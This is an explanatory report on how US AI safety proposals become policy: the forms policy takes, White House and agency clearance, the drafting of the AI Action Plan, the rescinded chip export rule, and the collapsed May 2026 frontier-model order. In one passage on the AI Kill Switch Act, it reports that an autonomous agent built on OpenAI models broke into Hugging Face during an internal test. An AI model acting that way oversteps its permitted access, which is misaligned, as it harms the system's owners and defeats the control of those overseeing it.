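# How AI safety proposals become national policy, through government review and outside advocacy

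## The offices and documents through which a proposal becomes policy

AI safety policy is the body of laws, orders, agreements and official practice through which governments try to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Several parts of the US government make this policy. Congress passes laws, the president directs the federal agencies, the agencies write detailed rules and run programmes, and several small offices around the president try to coordinate them all. Officials devise some measures themselves and take others from researchers, companies and campaign groups. A proposal (a specific measure that someone wants government to adopt) has little effect until it becomes a document that somebody has a duty, or at least a reason, to act on.

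Much of the American debate since 2023 has been about pre-release review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In such a review, government testers examine a model before the public can use it, to find out, for example, whether it would help someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon. An official's one-line proposal to "test frontier models before release" leaves open who does the testing, whether a company may refuse, and what happens when a model does badly. The answers depend heavily on the kind of document the proposal ends up in.

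### Seven forms for one proposal

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Usual time | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone the text covers, including companies | Months to years; most bills never pass | A later statute, or a court ruling |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where an existing statute allows | Weeks to months of drafting, then immediate effect | A later order, a statute or a court ruling |
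| National security memorandum | The president, through the National Security Council | Mainly defence, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies | Months | A later presidential directive |
| Agency rule | An agency using power that Congress gave it | The companies and people the rule covers | Often a year or more; an interim rule can be much faster | A new rule, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
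| Guidance | A White House office or an agency | Agencies in some cases, otherwise nobody | Months | The issuer withdraws or replaces it |
| Strategy document | The White House or a department | Nobody directly | About half a year | A new strategy, or plain neglect |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company | The signatories, on the terms they chose | Weeks to months | Either side leaves or renegotiates |

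No law fixes most of these times, and they vary a good deal.

A statute is the surest way to make every frontier developer submit to testing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026, closely resembles the invented proposal. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model.

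Such a bill would need the votes of 60 of 100 senators to overcome a filibuster (the minority's power to block a vote by prolonging debate), and of 67 senators and 290 members of the House of Representatives to override a presidential veto, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if united, they would therefore need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to enact it against President Trump's wishes. Wiblin, who favours strong AI laws, thinks passing a bill is probably achievable but overriding a veto would be pretty hard. The law firm Crowell & Moring,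 in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If the American AI Security Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will die and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

An executive order, a signed directive from the president to federal agencies, avoids all of this, but it commands only the president's own subordinates unless a statute already gives him power over somebody else. President Biden's main order on AI, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Biden had to rely on the Defense Production Act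 of 1950 to make companies report the results of their own tests. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made this reporting a regular duty, but had not finished it when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the order that day, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Trump's executive order on frontier models, of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access and rules out mandatory licensing. Such orders can be weak because of their standard closing provisions. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a copy of the order annotated by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces these provisions. Agencies carry out the order only as far as Congress has provided money, and nobody gains a right to enforce it in court. An outside group therefore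 has little basis for suing if an agency misses a deadline.

A national security memorandum serves much the same purpose for the defence and intelligence agencies, and parts of it can be secret. Biden used one in October 2024 to tell the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, to attempt voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. This instruction is almost word for word the same as the invented proposal, except that it places no obligation on the companies.

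An agency can issue rules that bind companies only if a statute authorises it to. It normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers them and then issues the final text, so a year is not a long time for a rule to take. Some rules can be issued faster, such as export controls, which are largely exempt from the ordinary comment procedure. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. Probably no agency now has the power to hold a model back until testers have finished with it, so bills on the subject usually order an agency to write rules, which means a second round of drafting after Congress passes the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, would give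 the Homeland Security Department 90 days to write its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Guidance and strategy documents have less force. Guidance from the White House budget office steers agencies' own use of AI, while the risk-management framework that Commerce's standards institute published in 2023 does not bind companies. A strategy sets out what an administration means to do, and officials use it to justify decisions they make in other forms. In May 2026, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025.

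Those agreements are the legally weakest form, and most of the documented testing has happened under them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. A company that signs can stop cooperating, but how free that choice is remains debatable. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, points out that developers will keep in mind how the government could reward or punish them, and TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* says early access could become an unofficial requirement for firms with federal contracts.

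### The offices

The main offices, as they stood in late 2026, were these:

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology and coordinates agencies, with little formal power of its own.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and runs much of the formal review of orders, bills and rules.
- The National Security Council brings together the president and his senior defence, intelligence and foreign-policy officials, and its staff prepares their decisions.
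- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, in a post that Congress created in 2021.
- The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, controls exports of advanced chips and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part.
- The Treasury, the finance ministry, shares the lead on the testing framework under the June order.
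- The NSA, the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, decides under the same order which models are capable enough in cyber operations to fall within the framework.
- The Homeland Security Department contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks and services such as water and electricity.

CAISI's name and place in government both changed during 2026. On 29 September Trump directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports, so CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks including voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assessments of foreign systems, but it lists no power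 to stop a release.

Who directs the center is less clear. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, described an informal reporting arrangement instead. Both stories rely on unnamed officials and describe a shift toward White House control, but the formal status of that change remains uncertain.

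The Super Intelligence Force was also created in October, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the tech industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Force has a coordinating role, not a regulatory one, and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Eastern Eye, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be.

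### Four stages

Headlines about AI policy often fail to distinguish four events: attention, drafting, approval and implementation. A proposal gets attention when officials or legislators start to treat the problem as one they must act on. Drafting turns the idea into exact words. Approval is the consent that the chosen form of policy requires. A bill needs the agreement of committees, both chambers and normally the president. An executive order needs the president's signature, usually after clearance, in which agencies and White House offices formally agree that the text may go forward. Implementation is the work that follows, such as hiring testers, obtaining models and running tests.

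Different people with different concerns control each stage, so a legislator's enthusiasm for a proposal does not carry over to the others. A legislator who wants to respond to an alarming incident needs a simple message. A drafter needs a definition that will withstand legal review, a budget official wants to know who pays, and the head of a testing team wants staff.

On a plain reading, the AI Kill Switch Act might well have failed to cover the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. But the breach began inside an internal OpenAI test, with a model OpenAI had not released, as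 Broadband Breakfast notes. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, and a redraft could extend it to such incidents.

Drafting can also split a coalition that agreed on the general aim. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have established oversight of frontier developers and barred states from adding certain duties of their own. After the midterms, Trahan began to rework the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. Both presumably still say they want federal oversight of frontier AI, but the bill must settle whether stricter state laws survive.

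Approval does not ensure that a policy is published or that agencies have the staff and money to carry it out. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what companies had been invited to do. The center with the most experience of such tests had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had stopped publishing its research, La Nación reports. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Michelle Nie of CNAS observes that the June order gives CISA more work, although the agency has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025.

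The American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy its model if the government fails to finish the review in time, MeriTalk reports. The provision protects companies from endless delay. But even if the bill became law, models could still be deployed untested if the NSA had too much work to finish its reviews in time.

The stages do not always come in order. Government testers were examining frontier models under voluntary agreements well before Congress had decided whether to establish their office, CAISI, in law. The House Science Committee did not advance Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into statute and authorize its funding until June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, an administration can rename, redirect or shrink the center without a change in the law.

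## What clearance is and how agencies change a text

Clearance is formal agreement that a text may go forward. It is separate from the security clearance that lets an official read secrets. An adviser who wants the president to sign an order on testing frontier models has to get clearance from the budget office, the Justice Department and, in practice, most of the agencies that would carry out the order. Each of them can ask for changes before it agrees, and these requests account for much of the difference between the first draft and the signed text.

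Consultation is weaker than clearance, because an official who consults another agency can ignore its opinion. OMB's *Circular No. A-19* (1979), which sets the procedure for agencies' bills and testimony, encourages agencies to consult one another early, but each must still send OMB its own submission so that the president can see the responsible officials' individual views. Public comment also gives outsiders no power to block a policy, so none of the people who sent the administration a little over 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan could have held it up. A veto is stronger than a refusal of clearance, because it stands unless enough people vote to override it. Someone more senior can usually overrule an office that refuses clearance, and the president can overrule any of his own offices.

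### The formal routes

Executive orders follow a route that President Kennedy set in *Executive Order 11030* (Office of the Federal Register, 1962). The agency that wants an order sends a draft to the director of OMB, with a letter explaining its purpose, background and effect. If the director approves, the draft goes to the attorney general, whose lawyers consider its form and legality. The Office of the Federal Register then checks for typing errors and sends the text to the president. In urgent cases the attorney general can send it directly to the president. CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, still carried these rules in September 2026.

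If OMB or the attorney general disapproves of a draft on this route, it can still go to the president as long as a statement of the reasons goes with it. For an order on frontier models, the legal check is probably the hardest to pass, because the drafter must cite the legal authority for any duty the order places on companies. The 1962 rules do not mention the agencies that will have to carry out the order. White House staff send them drafts as a matter of practice, so whoever is running the process largely decides how many agencies see a draft and for how long.

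The rules for bills are much more detailed. An agency that wants to send Congress a draft bill must first submit it to OMB, which circulates it to the affected agencies and White House offices. *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), allows a reviewing agency to support the bill, raise no objection, propose amendments or offer a complete substitute. Staff settle most disagreements by talking. If the bill conflicts with the administration's objectives, OMB withholds clearance and the agency may not send it to Congress.

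The same duty covers testimony, letters, informal talking points and written answers after a hearing, whenever they give views on legislation. If a committee asked the head of CAISI to testify on the American AI Security Act, OMB would first circulate the testimony to other agencies with a stake in the bill. These would presumably include the Defense Department, because the bill would assign the testing to the NSA. Under the 1979 circular, agencies should allow at least five working days for clearing testimony, and may need to allow months for a complicated bill.

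OMB replies with set phrases that show how strongly the president supports a bill. A bill "in accord with the program of the President" is one he will support personally and publicly. "Consistent with" means the administration wants the bill but the president will not attach his name to it, and "no objection" means OMB knows of no reason he would refuse to sign it. "Not in accord" is a warning to Congress that he may veto the bill. This advice lapses when a new Congress begins, so agencies will have to ask again about any AI bill that sponsors reintroduce in January 2027.

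Agencies have some room to disagree. Under the circular, an agency that OMB contradicts may keep its own view in a written report on a pending bill if it also prints OMB's advice. An agency may also draft a bill for a member of Congress without clearance if it states that the help commits neither the agency nor the administration. Vought describes less room for disagreement, saying that OMB makes sure letters and testimony fit administration policy before they go out. Review moves faster once Congress has passed a bill, because the president has ten days to act, not counting Sundays. The circular gives agencies two of those days to recommend signature or veto.

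Agency rules go through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB. Under *Executive Order 12866* (1993), an agency must submit any "significant" rule to OIRA with the reasons for it and an assessment of its costs and benefits. A rule is significant if, for example, it may affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, interfere with another agency's work or raise new legal or policy questions. A rule that made companies submit frontier models for testing would almost certainly qualify.

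OIRA has 90 days to review a draft rule. OMB's director can extend the period once, by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency can also ask for more time. If OIRA sends a rule back, it must explain why in writing. The president or vice president settles disputes that OIRA cannot resolve, but only at the request of OMB's director or the head of an agency with a significant interest. After the rule is published, the agency must identify the substantive changes made since it submitted the draft and say which ones OIRA suggested. The 1962 rules do not require this for executive orders, so outsiders are much more likely to be able to see how review changed a rule than how it changed an order.

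The 1993 order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from OIRA's review, but expressly excludes rules on exporting non-defence goods from that exemption. Commerce therefore has to clear controls on commercial AI chips with the other agencies, even though it can issue them without public comment.

Independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission used to write their rules outside this system. Trump brought them into it on 18 February with the White House's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), which exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order also forbids agency employees to advance an official legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's, unless one of them authorises it. If Congress created an AI regulator independent of the White House, as some people would like, OIRA would still review its significant rules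 under this order unless Congress or a later president provided otherwise.

National security policy has its own committees, which Trump set out in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) on his first day back in office. Policy coordination committees, made up mostly of assistant secretaries and chaired by a member of the council's staff, do the daily work. The Deputies Committee checks that an issue is ready for decision, and the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet members, tries to settle it. The Belfer Center's *US National Security Council* describes a system that sends options up to the president and his decisions back down.

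The Principals Committee can issue guidance without the president only if all its voting attendees choose the same option or formally abstain. A formal objection from any of them sends the issue to the full council. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who attends, which the national security adviser decides. The commerce secretary's department writes the chip export rules, but Trump's memorandum does not list him as a member of the council, so he attends only when the adviser wants him there.

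### How the AI Action Plan got through

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed none of these routes in full. Its main author was Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP. He described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* a few weeks after leaving government. The officials who reviewed his drafts may remember things differently.

Trump had ordered the plan in his first days in office, and OSTP led the writing. The plan recommended actions to agencies without using the mandatory "shall," and Ball says this gave him latitude to design his own clearance process. The executive orders that accompanied the plan went through the ordinary interagency process, in which agencies and White House offices exchange drafts and meet to settle a common text. By late April, Ball had a draft of the plan that he thinks was about 75 percent the same as the published version.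 He spent roughly the next two and a half months clearing it with the agencies.

The plan had three parts, with about a dozen objectives in each. Each objective had a paragraph of explanation and a few recommended actions, which totaled more than 90 across the plan. For each objective, Ball worked out which agencies the text named and which others had "equities", Washington's word for a stake that entitles an agency to be consulted. He then sent those agencies only that paragraph and its recommendations. An agency named in only one of five recommendations received all five. Commerce appeared so often that it saw nearly everything. Ball estimates that 20 or perhaps 40 separate reviews ran in parallel. The White House offices got the complete text about a month ahead and could comment on any of it. The agencies received the complete text at the very last minute, and even then he asked them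 to clear only their own passages.

Ball held the pen for most of this time, meaning he controlled the draft and decided which comments entered it. Any drafter would accept the many comments that simply improve a text, but a drafter has real power when comments conflict. Suppose one department wants the government to "require" security checks at data centres and another wants it to "encourage" them. The drafter picks the verb. The losing department can complain to someone more senior, but only if it cares enough about the verb to do so.

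Drafting the text gave Ball no authority over what happened afterwards, and a department that disliked the passage concerning it could have cleared that passage and then not acted on it. He therefore visited agencies in person to win over their leaders. He also had support within the White House. He says even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist the president's senior assistants when they all agree, and showing the White House offices the full text early was presumably a way to get that agreement.

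Splitting the text kept the number of comments down. Ball feared that a government-wide review of the whole plan would drag on, leak, and bring in objections from career officials he knew nothing about. Splitting the text probably also weakened the agencies' bargaining position. A department that sees an entire plan can offer to accept one passage in return for a change to another, but most of Ball's reviewers did not know what the other passages contained.

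Ball says less about a drawback of this method, which is that an agency cannot point out mistakes in passages it has not seen. If he failed to realise that an agency had a stake in an objective, the agency would have learned of the passage only when there was almost no time left to change it. Sending complete groups of recommendations reduced this risk, and so did having White House offices read the full text. Ball also had AI models play the reviewing agencies so that he could prepare for objections before officials raised them.

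Ball objected to short deadlines when he was the reviewer. He describes getting memos with a policy recommendation, "two hours to clear this" and none of the background, and he offers them as evidence that a "deep state" of permanent officials does as it likes. The deadlines seem weak evidence for that, since a drafter who was simply late would send much the same memo. In two hours a reviewer can spot a wrong name or an obvious legal problem, but can't find out whether the measure would work, and has little to put in writing as grounds for refusing. Most reviewers will probably agree, so a short deadline shifts power to the author, whatever the motive.

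Agencies got the complete text of the Action Plan too late to change much, but they had had weeks to work on their own parts. Ball therefore did not put them in quite the same position he had been in with those memos.

Secrecy can keep reviewers out. According to Ball, officials sometimes classify a discussion as top secret to limit who can take part, because everyone involved then needs the right clearance and a secure room. He wonders whether the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, has such a room. An agency with useful expertise on AI could miss a review because it lacks one.

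### The chip export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's last big AI measure was far more forceful than the Action Plan, but it lasted four months. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, Commerce released an interim rule on "AI diffusion", the spread of AI technology abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that the rule expanded controls on advanced chips and on model weights, the numbers that a trained AI model runs on. It also set up a worldwide licensing system with national caps on chip purchases. Small orders were exempt from both the licensing and the caps, and The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) puts the limit at roughly 1,700 advanced processors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the rule partly as a diplomatic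 tool that would let Washington trade access to chips for concessions from other governments.

Commerce issued the rule, but White House staff seem to have been a major force behind Biden's chip controls. Ball says he has heard, both publicly and privately, that staff in the Eisenhower building, which houses many White House offices, influenced the controls very heavily. Alan Estevez, who ran Commerce's export-control bureau, gave an account that fits with this, saying that he and Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior technology official, "argued all the time". According to *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, their group agreed that the United States should constrain China but disagreed about whether to use broad restrictions or narrower ones that left companies more flexibility. Their dispute was about the controls as a whole, so it does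 not show whose view prevailed on particular clauses of the January rule.

Public accounts give much less detail about how the agencies reviewed this rule than Ball gives about the Action Plan. The rule took effect immediately, and the public could comment only after it was issued. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) gives 15 May as both the deadline for comments and the date companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce bureau responsible for the rule, allowed a year for a few provisions. Companies that wanted changes could request them while preparing to comply with the existing text, or hope that the new president would change the rule in their favor.

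Companies objected anyway, apparently without having seen the final version. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" and "sweeping overreach" that would stifle innovation. The published document had 168 pages, so Breaking Defense (2025) inferred that Nvidia had been working from another version. Biden's officials replied that the rule would simplify licensing and ease sales to friendly countries, according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks* (2025). When asked whether tighter controls would push China to build its own industry, Estevez answered that the Chinese were already doing what they wanted to do.

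Commerce announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The department argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. It also called them "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule until it published a formal notice of repeal. Ball likes the idea of a global licensing rule but thinks this one was too complicated and grouped countries in a way that offended people.

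The interim rule came out a week before Trump replaced Biden, so its survival depended on the new administration, however well the old one's agencies had agreed among themselves. A wider review might have removed some of the rule's complexity, but Biden's agencies could not have cleared it on behalf of Trump's.

The replacement ran into trouble at an earlier stage. Ball had left the content of chip controls out of the Action Plan because Commerce writes its own export rules, and he says the Trump White House generally lets it do so. In February 2026 Commerce sent OIRA a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026), the draft would have made foreign buyers obtain US licences, and someone in the industry called it "diffusion 2.0". Commerce was also considering making foreign investment and security guarantees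 conditions of export. These proposals were hard to reconcile with Trump's willingness to sell advanced chips abroad.

AIBars' *Washington Pulls the Plug on Its Own AI Chip Export Blueprint* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after it appeared on OIRA's website, and gave no public explanation. According to Devdiscourse's *US Backtracks on AI Chip Export Rule Amid Administration Disputes*, a former official read the withdrawal as a sign of disagreement inside the administration, while a current one said the text had only ever been a draft. Outsiders may never find out which agency objected to what. The 1993 order requires OIRA to release the documents it exchanged with an agency only after the agency has published the rule or announced that it won't, and a silent withdrawal may not count as an announcement.

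A shortage of people who understood the subject could also have played a part. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that the National Security Council, which used to drive export controls, had been gutted, and that specialists had left Commerce in large numbers. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official told the publication. Ball sees the same change more favourably, as a return of responsibility to cabinet secretaries the president knows and trusts. The two views are compatible, since responsibility may well have moved to Commerce just as it was losing the staff needed to exercise it.

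### Delay, dilution and the case for review

Many officials complain that clearance makes policy slow and weak. Each reviewing agency has a reason to add a sentence protecting its own programme or to soften a verb that would create work for it, and few have a reason to cut anything. Ball says Biden's executive orders took many months and ran to 50 pages, which is an exaggeration if he means all of them. He is proud that the orders accompanying the Action Plan were short and finished quickly.

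Delay can also begin inside an agency, long before OMB sees a text. President Clinton's advisers found in 1993 that one agency needed an 18-foot flow chart to describe its internal review of rules. Concentrating decisions at the top doesn't necessarily reduce the delay. Ball's interviewer cited reports from May 2025 that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was personally approving every contract above $100,000, and that more than 200 contracts at the government's weather and oceans agency were waiting for him.

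Ball calls the interagency process "good and necessary", even though he designed his own way around part of it. A young White House adviser with a clever idea may not know that the State Department already does something similar, and an official with thirty years in an agency may see at once that the idea isn't feasible. Review also matters later, because the people who comment on a text often work for the agency that must carry it out. Ball says the Action Plan's requests surprised no agency's leadership. Agencies then began to cite the plan in support of their own projects, including some it had not called for.

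He credits that partly to the launch, where the president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries appeared, and partly to press coverage that was kinder than he had expected. It is hard to say how much the months of review added. There is even less evidence on whether review diluted the plan. Ball estimates that about a quarter of it changed after late April, but he names no passage that a reviewer improved or weakened.

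## Consensus among officials and how it breaks down

When officials say the agencies have reached consensus on a text, they may mean that every agency wants it. More often they mean that no agency objects strongly enough to delay it. Sometimes they mean that the president or a senior aide has decided and everyone else has accepted the decision. The paperwork looks much the same in each case because the same offices have cleared the text, and the difference becomes apparent when someone reconsiders.

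Active agreement from every participant is rare on contentious issues, but it is fairly durable because each agency will defend the text as partly its own. It is far more common for agencies simply not to object. An agency may stay silent because it has no view, had only two hours to read the text, or is saving its arguments for something it cares about more. It can easily withdraw its consent later because it never promised to defend the text. A decision imposed from above needs only the consent of the person at the top, and it lasts until that person or a successor reconsiders.

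In May 2026 the White House believed that no one influential still objected to its executive order on frontier models, but it learned on the morning of the signing that this was wrong.

### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the idea to compare countries' political systems. For an American statute, the House, the Senate and normally the president are veto players. For an executive order, the president is the only legal veto player. But his staff usually try to resolve an agency's serious objections before they bring him the text, so an agency can have something close to a veto in practice.

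When many agencies must all accept a text, approval can be unlikely even if each agency is very likely to accept it. Suppose each agency accepts with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With two agencies, the probability that both accept is 0.81. With 20, the probability that all accept is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 0.12.

Real agencies do not decide independently, because they read the same text, work for the same president and watch what the others do. A legal flaw may make several object at once, and a sign that the president badly wants the order will make all of them more likely to accept. If the 20 agencies always reached the same answer, the probability that they all accept would be 0.9, the same as for a single agency. The true probability will usually be above the 0.12 for independent decisions, although opposed interests can lower it, because an edit that satisfies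 one agency may lead another to object.

The example also assumes that each agency can only accept or reject the text, but an agency that dislikes a clause usually asks for a different one. If edits settle four out of five objections, each agency has only a 0.02 probability of blocking the text, and the text gets past all 20 about 67 percent of the time. On average, two of the 20 agencies will still object, and most of those objections will change the wording, so a long list of reviewers is more likely to change a text than to block it.

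In a second invented example, an official thinks the ideal pre-release review lasts 14 days and dislikes deviations equally in both directions. Having no review counts as zero days, which is 14 days from the ideal. If there is currently no review, the official would therefore accept a new one shorter than 28 days, be indifferent to one of exactly 28, and reject one of 30.

By the same reasoning, a colleague whose ideal is 90 days prefers any review shorter than 180 days to none. The two can agree on any length below 28 days, and the colleague has little bargaining power because even a one-week review is better to them than none. People who want more testing are in this position whenever the alternative is no testing.

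Without an order, though, the review period may not stay at zero. If the first official expects a serious cyberattack to push a frightened government into 60-day reviews, any shorter review becomes acceptable to that official. Much of the argument over the 2026 order was about what would happen without one.

### The signing that Trump called off

The order was partly a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in software. The administration first raised the idea of a mandatory review, then distanced itself from it in early May, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had publicly compared their plan to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before sale. By the time the companies saw details of the order,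 the review had become voluntary, and developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days.

A White House team had spent months negotiating closer oversight of AI and had consulted a range of executives, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* gives the period as weeks, citing The Washington Post. Both may be right if the talks on oversight began before work on this order.

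CNN's Gold and Holmes reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some of the companies wanted 14 days instead of 90. Politico's Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) add in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The draft partly met that request by letting the head of the NSA decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". OpenAI supported the order's general outline, and a senior White House official told Politico, in remarks repeated by The Daily Beast, that all the companies had agreed to abide by the order. If so, the companies that wanted 14 days had agreed to the text despite disliking the 90-day figure.

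The administration was divided too. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, which summarises Politico's reporting, places Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a camp that wanted greater barriers around models like Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted little regulation but a voluntary first look at new models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the president's AI and crypto "czar" until March, led those who wanted the government to stay out. The draft was close to what Bessent and Wiles wanted.

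Early in the week of the planned signing, Michael Kratsios of OSTP, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, briefed Sacks on the order. Sacks indicated that he could accept it, Mint reports, but pressed for a shorter window. The White House sent out invitations on Wednesday, 20 May. That night Sacks began to raise broader concerns, and on Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", an official told Cai and colleagues. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

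Sacks told the president that companies were cooperating anyway, that reviews would slow them down, and that China would gain. He also argued that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice, because no company would dare release a model without government approval. He worried that the process would cover even small updates to existing models, and that a later administration might use it as a weapon.

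White House officials responded to some of these concerns, according to Mint, by saying that minor updates fell outside the process and that the order would not bind a future administration. The second point is legally correct, but a successor who wanted tougher reviews would still inherit a working benchmark, experienced testers and companies used to handing over their models, though the successor would gain no new power to compel an unwilling company.

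### Who changed Trump's mind

The evidence that Sacks stopped the signing is good, but nearly all of it comes from unnamed sources. Politico, the Washington Post and Axios reported his role within about a day. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Wiles told others Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call.

The evidence that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg influenced the decision is weaker. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and the Washington Post reported that their calls helped persuade him not to sign. Musk called this false, writing that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him "only" after declining to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Meta also disputed the story and said Zuckerberg had spoken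 to the president only after the decision.

One version of the Post's story has a timeline that partly fits the denials. According to *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, on the Greek site enikos.gr, one source said that Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. Later on Thursday he spoke to executives including Musk and Zuckerberg, then told his staff that the order could not go ahead. If so, Musk and Zuckerberg could have reinforced a decision that Trump had already made. Musk and Meta had an interest in denying involvement, and officials whose order had just collapsed had an interest in blaming outsiders. By 2 June, Lennett was describing an "overnight pressure campaign" by all three men without mentioning the denials.

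Other explanations do not depend on anyone's call. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and thought it could have been "a blocker". A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". People in the industry also questioned why the Treasury should have a leading role in fixing software vulnerabilities, and whether a company that had given the US government a model could still share it with allied governments for their own tests.

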